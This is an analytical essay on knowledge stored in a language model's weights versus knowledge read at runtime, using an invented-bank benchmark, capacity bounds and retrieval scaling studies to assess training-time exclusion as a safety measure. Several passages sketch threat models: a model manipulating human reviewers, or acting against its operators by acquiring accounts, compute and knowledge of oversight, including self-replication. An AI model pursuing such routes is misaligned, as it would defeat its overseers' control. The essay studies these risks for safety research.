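# Knowledge acquired at runtime compared with knowledge learned in training: friction, cost, limits, and what they mean for safety by exclusion

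## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge supplied at runtime

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can draw on two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the model can use it without reading anything. Runtime knowledge is what the model reads while it works, in a prompt, a retrieved document, a search result or the output of a software tool, and it does not change the weights. Most systems in use combine the two. The difference matters for AI safety because some researchers have proposed keeping certain subjects out of a model's training, which protects little if the model can learn about those subjects by reading at runtime.

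*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents at an invented bank. In one case that it writes out in full, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's protocol starts with four checks: no open disputes, no replacement card on its way, an account past a minimum age, and no money owing. This customer owes $75, so the agent has to arrange that payment first. It then looks up whether the customer has already tried to close the card within the past year. If so, it closes the account without making any offers. If not, it asks for the reason and records it. A customer of two years or more who complains about the fee is offered a year without it, while a newer one is offered a downgrade to a free card. This customer has held the card for three years, accepts the waiver and keeps the card. An agent that misses a step or takes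 the steps out of order fails the test.

Suppose a model had learned all this in training. Its training data would have included the protocol many times, along with complaints about it, worked examples, and everyday conversations of people who close accounts. When the customer writes, the model starts the first check without looking up any rules. It still has to read the customer's balance, which training could not have put in the weights.

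Now suppose the model learned nothing about this bank in training. The protocol is somewhere in the 698 documents it can search, which total about 195,000 tokens. The model must try search terms, read the results, and identify the tools mentioned there that it does not yet have. In the solution that Shi and colleagues wrote, seven of the fifteen steps just unlock tools that are named only in the documents, and the searches are extra. Both routes can end with the same waiver on the same card. Experiments are needed to show how often each does and what resources it uses.

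### How training stores a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely, with no separate step for storing individual facts.

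In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorized sentence would not help. The models first learned general statistics, such as which attribute values are common. Their performance then plateaued while they could not yet tell individuals apart, and only afterwards did they learn each person's attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished learning, which suggests that a model spends the plateau developing the attention patterns it needs to recall facts.

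Earlier work, summarised by Zucchet and colleagues, describes that machinery. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token. The result serves as a query to the feed-forward layers, which behave much like a key-value database, and a late attention layer then selects the attribute needed for the sentence. It is less clear how far this extends to something like the bank's protocol, which is an ordered set of conditions rather than a single attribute of a single subject.

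How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares these two quantities in OLMo, an open model. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. A model would therefore recall one bank's internal rules poorly, because they rarely appear in training text, but it would know well what "dispute", "balance" and "account" mean and roughly how banks behave. If developers removed banking from the training text, the model would mostly lose this common background.

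### How a model reads its context

At runtime, a model works from a context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own output. That output includes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before an answer. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once.

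Attention does the reading. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. When the model is at position $t$, a head gives each token $i$ up to that point the weight

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and passes on the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights add up to one, so every token competes with all the others for a fixed amount of attention. To avoid recomputing keys and values at each step, the system keeps them in a key-value cache, which holds these intermediate results for every token in the context and which the model consults as it writes each new token. The cache grows with the text.

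A small share of a model's attention heads, typically less than 5% according to *DySCO* (2026), a paper on long-context methods, does most of the retrieval from the context. Wu and colleagues identified these "retrieval heads" in 2025. They copy needed text from far back in the context to the place where the model is writing. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) recounts that masking them sharply reduces factual accuracy on long inputs, while masking other heads does not. A rule in the context is thus available word for word, which a rule in the weights may not be. But the model interprets the rule using its weights, and a model that had never learned what a disputed transaction is would have to work that out from the context too.

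In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in an external store and places them in the context before the model answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form as retrieve-then-read, with one query, one batch of passages and one answer. In agentic search, the model decides when, where and how to search, reads the results and searches again, often over many steps. This can matter in the bank case, where the customer's opening message mentions closing a card and a high fee but not paying off $75 from a checking account. A single search on that message could easily miss the document that names the payment tool. *T-Search* (2026), which presents an open search model, says more generally that RAG assumes a query with the question as posed will find the answer. Agents that search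 in many rounds don't rely on this assumption, but the paper describes them as slow and expensive.

The line between weights and context is not perfectly sharp, because some methods, usually called test-time training, update part of a network's weights while it processes its input. *Nested Learning* (2025) classes these methods as a form of in-context learning because what the network learns does not persist once the context is gone. For most purposes, they work like supplying information in the context, even though they change weights.

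### Why anyone would leave knowledge out

Training-time exclusion means keeping material on a subject out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. The best-known version confines a model to technical work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) calls this STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train the model purely on abstract problems from those fields and check that it does not reason about anything else, using transparency tools that inspect what a network computes. A model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people, and it might still deliver large benefits in areas such as protein folding.

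Hubinger acknowledges three weaknesses. A model that stays within its technical sandbox could still create other models that do not. Many valuable jobs lie outside science and engineering. And a STEM AI could not help with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because its safety comes from not modelling people. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means of controlling it.

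Hubinger draws on *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) that gives the argument more fully. Suppose an advanced AI designs a mass transit system and the plan looks good to the people who review it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because it suits the reviewers, and their review is no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in a system that models people could have much worse results than the same error in one that does not.

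They do not regard the case as settled. A transit system is for people, so even specifying the task reveals something about them, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. It is also hard to tell a system what to do without giving it some idea of what people want. Similarly, a model under human supervision can learn about its supervisors from their corrections.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge of institutions, economies and infrastructure as well as human psychology. An AI system that set out to act against its operators' wishes would need money, accounts, computers and some idea of who checks what, as well as scientific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists financial systems, energy grids and cloud platforms among the critical environments where losing control of an AI would matter most, and opening accounts and initiating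 payments among the permissions that raise the risk. It also reports that, as of early 2026, models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks for access to cloud computing, which is a step towards self-replication. Passing such a check, like closing a credit card, depends on knowing how an institution works.

Neither Hubinger's account of STEM AI nor the 2019 essay discusses a model that reads about the missing subject while it works. Both were written before language models routinely came with search tools. Hubinger's transparency tools would in principle catch such reading, but exclusion alone would not. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem experimentally, using models that had learned little of the biology their developers had filtered out but could still use it when it appeared in the context.

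### Four claims about runtime knowledge

Excluding knowledge from training can still make a model safer if reading that knowledge at runtime is a poor substitute for having learned it. Four claims imply that it is, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

One claim is that runtime knowledge is slower and more expensive to use. If so, the system at the bank would need more tokens, more tool calls and more time to reach the same success rate, and the gap would remain after it had stored and reused what it read. Evidence against the claim would be that the extra cost and delay were trivial compared with those of the whole task, or that they disappeared after the first customer. A full comparison must also include the cost of training the knowledge into the model.

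Runtime knowledge may also be shallower than knowledge learned in training. A model that has just read the closure protocol might recite it correctly but mishandle a customer whose situation the protocol covers only by implication. The claim is supported if this model falls further behind one trained on the protocol as questions move from plain ones to exceptions and unfamiliar cases, even with the protocol in its context throughout. If it does as well or better on the hard cases, the claim is wrong.

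The model also has to integrate new material, combining it with other new material and with what it already knows. In another case from Shi and colleagues, a customer asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But a customer with any closed account can't open the business account, and closing the checking account leaves only a 12-day-old account, when the rules for the new savings account require 14 days. The rules are in separate documents, and none of them gives the right order. If a model given the rules at runtime applied each one correctly on its own but failed to combine them, while a model with the same rules in its weights succeeded, that would be evidence that knowledge supplied at runtime is harder to integrate. If both failed equally, the difficulty would lie in the reasoning rather than in how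 the model acquired the rules.

The last claim is that context length limits runtime knowledge. The context window sets a hard limit, but accuracy may fall before the input reaches it, even when the input contains the needed passage. A large window can hold one bank's documents but not the working knowledge of a whole financial system, so a model that hadn't learned that knowledge in training would have to choose what to read. The claim would be weaker if accuracy stayed steady up to the full length of the window, or if search or note-taking let a model work well with far more text than the window holds.

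### What a fair comparison needs

All four claims compare two routes, so a test of them should change only the route. In the ideal experiment, developers train two copies of one model on the same text, but add the bank's documents to one copy's training data. That copy takes a closed-book test, without the documents in its context, and the other takes the same test open-book. Both get the same tools for acting on accounts and the same allowance for chain of thought.

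A comparison can easily fall short of this standard. If the open-book model already half knows the material, its score is weak evidence of how well it reads, so it also needs a closed-book test to show that it fails without the documents. If the two models differ in size or date, the stronger one will probably score higher whether it learns the material in training or reads it at runtime. An open-book model may also fail either because it didn't find the right page or because it misused it. Researchers separate these causes by giving the model gold documents, which are exactly the documents a task requires. The models that Shi and colleagues tested failed most of the bank tasks even with the gold documents in context, so search was not their only problem. The difference between scores with gold documents and scores with ordinary search measures how much performance a model loses by having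 to find the documents.

Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model twice for one experiment, so many studies put the knowledge into the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. Fine-tuning can give very different results from pretraining, the long first training on a vast amount of text, even though both change the weights.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of a small model identical training on the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both completed such sentences almost perfectly. When asked with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy got 0% right and the second 97.7%. The copies differed only in an earlier stage of training, when the second had seen other facts in five different forms. The first copy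 still got 0% after four times as much training on the new facts. Earlier practice helped a good deal even when it used wrong capitals, so the model carried over a way of retrieving facts rather than the facts themselves. A model could therefore score zero on a closed-book test in the wrong format even though its weights contain the answers.

Using a fact in reasoning is harder than recalling it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that the models had mostly not known. The models then recalled at least 97% of the facts, but scored between 5% and 18% on questions that required chaining two of them, such as which drug targets a gene that is active in the embryo. When the researchers copied the model's internal representation of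 the subject from one layer to another, using whichever pair of layers worked best, accuracy on these questions rose by a factor of two to six. Copying adds no information, so the facts were already in the network, but in a place where the reasoning did not reach them.

Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge a model already has. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data recovered part of the loss. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews other studies, which found that fine-tuning on new facts is slow, can make a model hallucinate, and generalises worse than supplying the same facts in context.

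This last finding concerns fine-tuning, whereas exclusion removes a subject from pretraining. A model may do better on a task by reading about a subject than by being fine-tuned on it, yet still do worse than a model that learned the subject in pretraining. An experiment that treats fine-tuning as equivalent to pretraining may therefore make exclusion look less effective than it is. On plain recall, the bias can run the other way, because fine-tuning repeats the tested facts far more often than pretraining would have. Training models from scratch with and without the subject avoids both problems, but each model requires a full training run, so the ones researchers have built for this purpose are small.

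## Storage limits of weights, context and external stores

Weights, a context window and a disk can each hold a limited number of bits, and every fact uses some of them. If a fact has $V$ equally likely values, recording which one is true takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so recording a person's birth city from 200 possibilities takes 7.6 bits.

### How much fits in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew the attributes at random, so they knew that each biography contained about 47 bits, not counting the name. They could then use a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights must hold. Models of many shapes and sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

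Reaching that level took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 at 1,000.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) puts later estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li also tested whether newer models fit more facts into the same number of parameters, using questions that ranged from common knowledge to the research topics of little-cited scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size, even though other researchers had found that general capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months. Li's explanation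 is that better training can compress a skill, but a model has to store facts that can't be deduced, such as the year an obscure contest began.

### Looking facts up instead

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this kind and compares it with what a model can do by querying a database. The paper appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

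A fact here is a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of names, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attributes and $\mathcal{V}_a$ the possible values of attribute $a$. If a type of model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can memorise every possible dataset of this form, then

$$P \ge \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \log_2 |\mathcal{V}_a|.$$

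The proof is a counting argument. The parameters have at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. There are $\left(\prod_a |\mathcal{V}_a|\right)^{|\mathcal{N}|}$ possible datasets, and each must have its own setting. Taking logarithms gives the bound. In the experiments, each person had four attributes, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, which comes to 31 bits per person. At an effective 2 bits per parameter, each extra person requires about 16 more parameters.

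For lookup, Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer every question about any such database, provided it can query the database. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names or values. Given "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Early layers track each token's position and compare the opening words with the known question templates. A match with "Where was" raises an internal flag for the attribute "birthplace".
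2. The flag makes the model write the fixed part of the database command, which asks for a birthplace.
3. The model works out how many tokens the name has by subtracting the template's words from the question. An attention head then copies the name into the command, one token at a time.
4. The database returns "Germany", and the model copies that into its answer.

The database can grow without limit because the circuit doesn't depend on individual facts, such as who Thierry de Sienne is. But the circuit does need a detector for each kind of question, and the proof assumes that a correctly written command always retrieves the right value. The weights must therefore still hold the knowledge of what to look up, even though the facts are stored elsewhere. A model that had never learned what a disputed transaction is might be unable to match a question about one to the database's "dispute status"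 field.

The lookup theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Houliston and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that reached 95% recall. Models that had to memorise needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. Models with a database also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, they memorised answers despite having the database, and did badly on databases of new facts. With more, they learned to write the query, which also worked on new databases.

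The same group fine-tuned six existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts lowered scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a passage. Small models' scores fell most, but larger models' scores also fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Training the models to use the database took fewer than 20 steps and left the scores almost unchanged, but each answer then required an extra query. Because the drop in scores came from fine-tuning, it is weak evidence about the effect of learning facts throughout pretraining.

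### The same material in context and in weights

Houliston and colleagues count the facts that a model recalls correctly. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, instead measure how much better a model predicts the answer to a new question after reading some material or being fine-tuned on it. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer, its code length is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction has a short code length. The gain is the code length without the material minus the code length with it.

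Let $Q$ be the answer to be predicted and $Z$ the memory that the model builds from the material, which is either the key-value cache or the fine-tuned weights. Chlon and Huang proved that, on average over the possible materials and questions,

$$\text{expected gain} = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(P_Q \,\|\, p_0\right) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{Q|Z} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid Z)\right).$$

$\mathrm{KL}$ measures, in bits, how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. The three terms are:

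- **Bits stored**, $I(Q;Z)$, is the information about the answer that the memory contains, whether or not the model uses it.
- **Prior repair** is the distance between the true spread of answers, $P_Q$, and the model's guesses before it saw the material, $p_0$. Even a context that does not reveal the answer can supply this part, for example by showing which answers are allowed.
- **Decoding loss** is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction anyone could make from the same memory.

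Suppose a bank's deadline for disputing a charge is one of eight lengths, all equally likely. Before reading anything, the model assigns a probability of 1/16 to each of the eight and the remaining 1/2 to deadlines that no bank uses, so its code length for the right deadline is 4 bits. A document in the context then states the deadline. The document stores 3 bits and the prior repair accounts for 1 more, so a perfect reader would save all 4. If the model gives the right deadline a probability of only 1/2 after reading the document, its code length is 1 bit, so the gain is 3 bits and the decoding loss is 1 bit.

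When a document fits in the context window, a transformer's cache preserves all of it, so the context already stores all the information about the deadline that the document contains. Fine-tuning on the same document can't provide more, and the prior repair is the same for both routes. Chlon and Huang therefore conclude that fine-tuning can add at most the decoding loss in context, which is the information the model fails to extract from the document. In the bank example, that loss is 1 bit.

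The bound no longer applies if the documents overflow the context window and the page with the deadline drops out. The remaining pages can still correct the model's prior, but this gains at most 1 bit if they don't hint at the deadline. A fine-tune on all the documents could gain up to 4 bits. Fine-tuning gains more than context when the information lost from the window exceeds the fine-tune's storage and decoding losses minus the decoding loss in context.

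Chlon and Huang tested this on a three-layer transformer that learned small regression problems, for which they could calculate every term. With a window of 16 examples, the gain from context stopped growing at about 7 bits. The gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 with 1,024. It exceeded the gain from context only with sixteen times as many examples as the window could hold. When all the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse.

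They also ran a memory test on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 saw eight tokens from a passage and had to predict the next 24. It either had the passage in its context or had been fine-tuned on the passage for a number of epochs (complete passes over the text). The table gives the range of code lengths across four passages, in bits per token, where lower is better.

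| Passage length | Read in context | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 | 2.91–4.46 | 0.23–0.36 |
| 4,096 tokens | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 | 2.44–2.96 | 0.30–0.39 |

On the short passages, reading the text once in context helped GPT-2 more than four epochs of training, but less than sixteen. The bound implies that the advantage of sixteen epochs must come from decoding loss, because the text was in the window and GPT-2 did not copy it perfectly. On the long passages, the window held only the last 960 tokens, and four epochs of training clearly helped more than reading. The sizes of these gaps are specific to an old, small model, but the bound holds for any model.

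The bound also assumes that both routes start from the same material, but a model that learned about banking in pretraining was trained on far more than one manual. Its advantage over a model given only the manual at runtime can therefore exceed the decoding loss.

### Comparing the capacities

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, that is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. A window of a million tokens, at 16 bits per token, holds 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, which is 875 times less. Sixteen bits is enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 65,536, so it is a generous allowance for ordinary text, much of which is predictable. GPT-2 needed only 3.99 bits per token on a Wikipedia paragraph that Chlon and Huang tried. (The key-value cache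 for those tokens takes up far more memory than 2 megabytes, but it contains no more information about the text.)

An ordinary one-terabyte disk holds more than 500 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. The model can retrieve only what is in the store, and it can consider only as much of that at once as fits in its context window.

The invented bank's 195,000 tokens of documents would fill about a fifth of the million-token window, so a model has room to learn about one institution at runtime. The same amount from each of ten thousand institutions would fill nearly 2,000 windows. An agent could still work through it all by reading a few pages at a time and taking notes, as long as each step depended on only a few pages. If a decision depended on details scattered across thousands of institutions' documents, the agent would have to rely on summaries and would lose whatever they left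 out. Accuracy can also fall well before the window is full. Knowledge in the weights doesn't have to be loaded into the window, though a model may still fail to recall it.

### What a search can return

A large store is useful only if the search finds the right documents. Houliston and colleagues assumed a database queried with exact commands, but most document search relies on embeddings. One neural network turns each document into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, which the system stores. Another network turns the query into a vector of the same length, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's vector.

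Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a fixed length cannot return every possible set of documents. Suppose that for each set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some query should rank those $k$ above all the others, with a gap in score of at least $2\gamma$. Then the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d.$$

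Each set needs its own query vector. No two of these vectors can be close together, because each must retrieve a document that the other does not, and only a limited number of well-separated vectors of length 1 fit into $d$ dimensions. With a gap of 0.2 and ten million documents, returning any pair requires at least 14 dimensions, and returning any set of 1,000 requires at least 4,257. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 dimensions. For returning any ten of the bank's 698 documents, the formula gives a minimum of only 21 dimensions.

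The number of dimensions needed depends much more on the size of the answer set than on the size of the store, so the bound does little to limit large stores. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for every set of $k$ documents if the gap may be as small as necessary. For the largest possible gap, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to $k \log n$, where $n$ is the number of documents in the store. Going from a million documents to a billion therefore raises it by only about half.

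Real search models fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of what people like and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their top 100 results. Too few dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. On a version with only 46 profiles, the researchers found 12-dimensional vectors that separate every pair, yet models with many more dimensions still failed. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored almost perfectly on the full set, but its score on the small set fell by nearly 90% when the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms.

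Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to the network that encodes the query. On 20 datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate the best query vector they could find for each question. Those vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly every dataset, while vectors from trained networks rarely retrieved more than 50%. After fine-tuning on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few keywords with the documents that answer them, a 4-billion-parameter encoder retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training questions but 25% for new ones.

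More training may not always close this gap. Wikum and colleagues constructed a retrieval task that a small network can perform perfectly, but that every learner in a broad class needs exponentially many steps to learn. Learners in this class use their training data only through averages, and under some conditions they include the standard way of training neural networks.

These results concern a single search with a single vector. An agent can also rephrase a failed query, search by keyword as well as by embedding, or, when the store is small, skip the search and read the whole store. When Weller and colleagues put all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions into the context of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, it answered every question correctly. The bank's whole manual would also fit into a large context window, but the records of a national payment system would not. To search those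 records, a model unfamiliar with the subject would have to guess which words the right document uses.

### Stored facts and used facts

The capacity theorems treat facts as independent, which is the worst case. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same invented family share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to reach the same recall. Banks have similar rules, so a model could probably hold more of them than it could unrelated facts. Someone who reads one bank's manual without already knowing the common pattern has to learn it along with the exceptions.

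A larger omission is whether a model can use what it has stored. Houliston and colleagues count a dataset as learned if the model returns the recorded value when asked in a fixed form. The fine-tuned models that Dai, Rao and colleagues studied would nearly pass that test, yet they mostly failed to chain two facts. Houliston and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which tested models including GPT-4 on four uses of stored facts: retrieving an attribute, classifying it, comparing two attributes, and finding a person from an attribute. The models were competent only at retrieving an attribute.

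Material in the context can go unused too. Chlon and Huang gave GPT-2 a table of four invented facts, each with eight possible values, so the table contained 12 bits. The whole table was in the context window, but GPT-2's answers conveyed only 5.14 bits.

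## Experiments that replace pretraining data with a retrieval store

To measure how well a model performs when it has to look something up instead of having learned it, researchers train models on some text, put the same or other text in a searchable store, and compare what each contributes. A disk can hold far more text than a model's weights, but that difference in capacity doesn't measure performance.

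REALM, published by Guu and colleagues in 2020, was among the first systems to build retrieval into pretraining. Its store, Wikipedia, held under 5 billion tokens. In 2022, Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO a store of about 1.7 trillion tokens and showed that a model with a large store can match a bigger model that has no store. But they used the full store only to measure text prediction, and used a small Wikipedia store for other tasks.

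In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested a store of 1.4 trillion tokens on question answering, placing the three best-matching passages before each question. The store raised the trivia score of Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.1% to 77.0%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, the score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%. A store of under 100 billion tokens was enough for this model to beat the 13-billion-parameter version on factual questions, but no store was enough on MMLU.

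The benefit also depended on how well the model was trained. Pythia, an older family of models, gained about as much from the store on factual questions as the better-trained OLMo models. On MMLU, OLMo improved with the store, but even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model stayed near random guessing. A model seems to need little training to copy a stated fact from a passage, but much more to reason with the passage.

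### A scaling law for trained and stored text

Shao and colleagues mostly used existing models, so they could not choose the models' training documents. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, using the OLMo-2 design at six sizes from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained them on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. The retrieval stores held up to 20 billion tokens, either from pages the model had trained on or from other DCLM pages. For each question, a search program added five passages of about 900 tokens to the context.

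The nine benchmarks cover school science, common sense and factual recall. The factual ones are Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and SimpleQA, which has short questions with a single answer. The main measure was a loss, $L$, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark:

$$L = L_0 + A\,n^{-\alpha} + B\,d^{-\beta} - C\,n^{-\delta}\left(\frac{d/n}{10}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta\, r)$$

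Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $d$ the number of training tokens and $r$ the number of tokens in the store, all in billions. The other letters are fitted constants.

- $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training text.
- $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ is the loss due to the model's limited size, and $B\,d^{-\beta}$ is the loss due to limited training. Each shrinks more and more slowly as the model or its training text grows.
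- $\log(1+\eta\,r)$ describes how the benefit of the store grows with its size. Once $\eta\,r$ is large, every doubling of the store adds the same amount.
- $C\,n^{-\delta}$ adjusts that benefit for the size of the model. If $\delta$ is positive, small models benefit more.
- The term in brackets adjusts it for the amount of training per parameter, relative to 10 tokens. If $\zeta$ is positive, lightly trained models benefit more.

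On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, therefore gets a quarter of the benefit ($10^{-0.604} \approx 0.25$). Training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens cuts the benefit to 55%. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks.

To test the formula, Singh and colleagues used it to predict results for combinations of model size and training that they had left out of the fit. The average error was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler formula in which every model gets the same benefit from the store and 9.2% for one that ignores the store.

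Small stores gave most of the benefit. Singh and colleagues tested stores of up to 20 tokens per parameter, but in the median case a store with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain they measured. For the smallest model, one token per parameter is 30 million tokens of random web pages, about as much text as a few hundred novels. A store that small is unlikely to contain the answers to many obscure questions. When the researchers read some of the retrieved passages, they found that these often matched the topic of a factual question without stating the answer.

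Much of the gain may therefore be what Chlon and Huang call prior repair, where a passage makes the right answer more probable by showing what kind of answer to expect. If so, the 91% figure does not mean that a small store can supply most of the knowledge in a subject. The data also do not show how small a store could be and still help, because the fitted $\eta$ was the highest value allowed on every benchmark.

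### More probable answers and more correct answers

A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 2%, and a passage on the topic raises these to 3% and 5%. The loss on the right answer falls, but the model still picks the wrong one. A model that is better at reading might use the same passage to tell the two apart.

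Singh and colleagues found this difference when they refitted the formula to error rates on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ became negative on all six, so larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from the store. The researchers could not fit the formula to Natural Questions or SimpleQA, where the share of exactly correct answers hardly varied. Retrieval did correct some individual answers. With it, one model changed its answer for the minimum age to buy a BB gun from 5 to 18.

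The gain in accuracy doesn't keep growing with scale. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five larger models and let them search the same datasets they had trained on. The smallest took about four times as much computation to train as the largest model in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The table gives MMLU scores. The last column uses a curve fitted by Fang and colleagues to estimate how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without retrieval.

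| Training computation (operations) | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3× |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2× |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7× |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2× |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9× |

The gain shrinks from 12 percentage points to less than 6, but retrieval removes about 23% of the errors at every scale. The two studies suggest that a model must first be capable enough to use what it retrieves, and that as it improves further, retrieval has fewer errors left to correct. This is only a rough picture, because the studies used different benchmarks and search programs.

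### New text and text the model has already seen

A model benefits from looking up text it has already trained on, because training stores a fact reliably only after many exposures, and most web pages appear in training once or a few times. Reading a page again gives the model details that its weights did not keep.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of the benefit comes from such re-reading. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, a store of pages the model had already seen gave 72% to 92% of the gain from a store of new pages. The remaining 8% to 28% came from the text being new. This share was largest in lightly trained models and approached zero as training per parameter increased.

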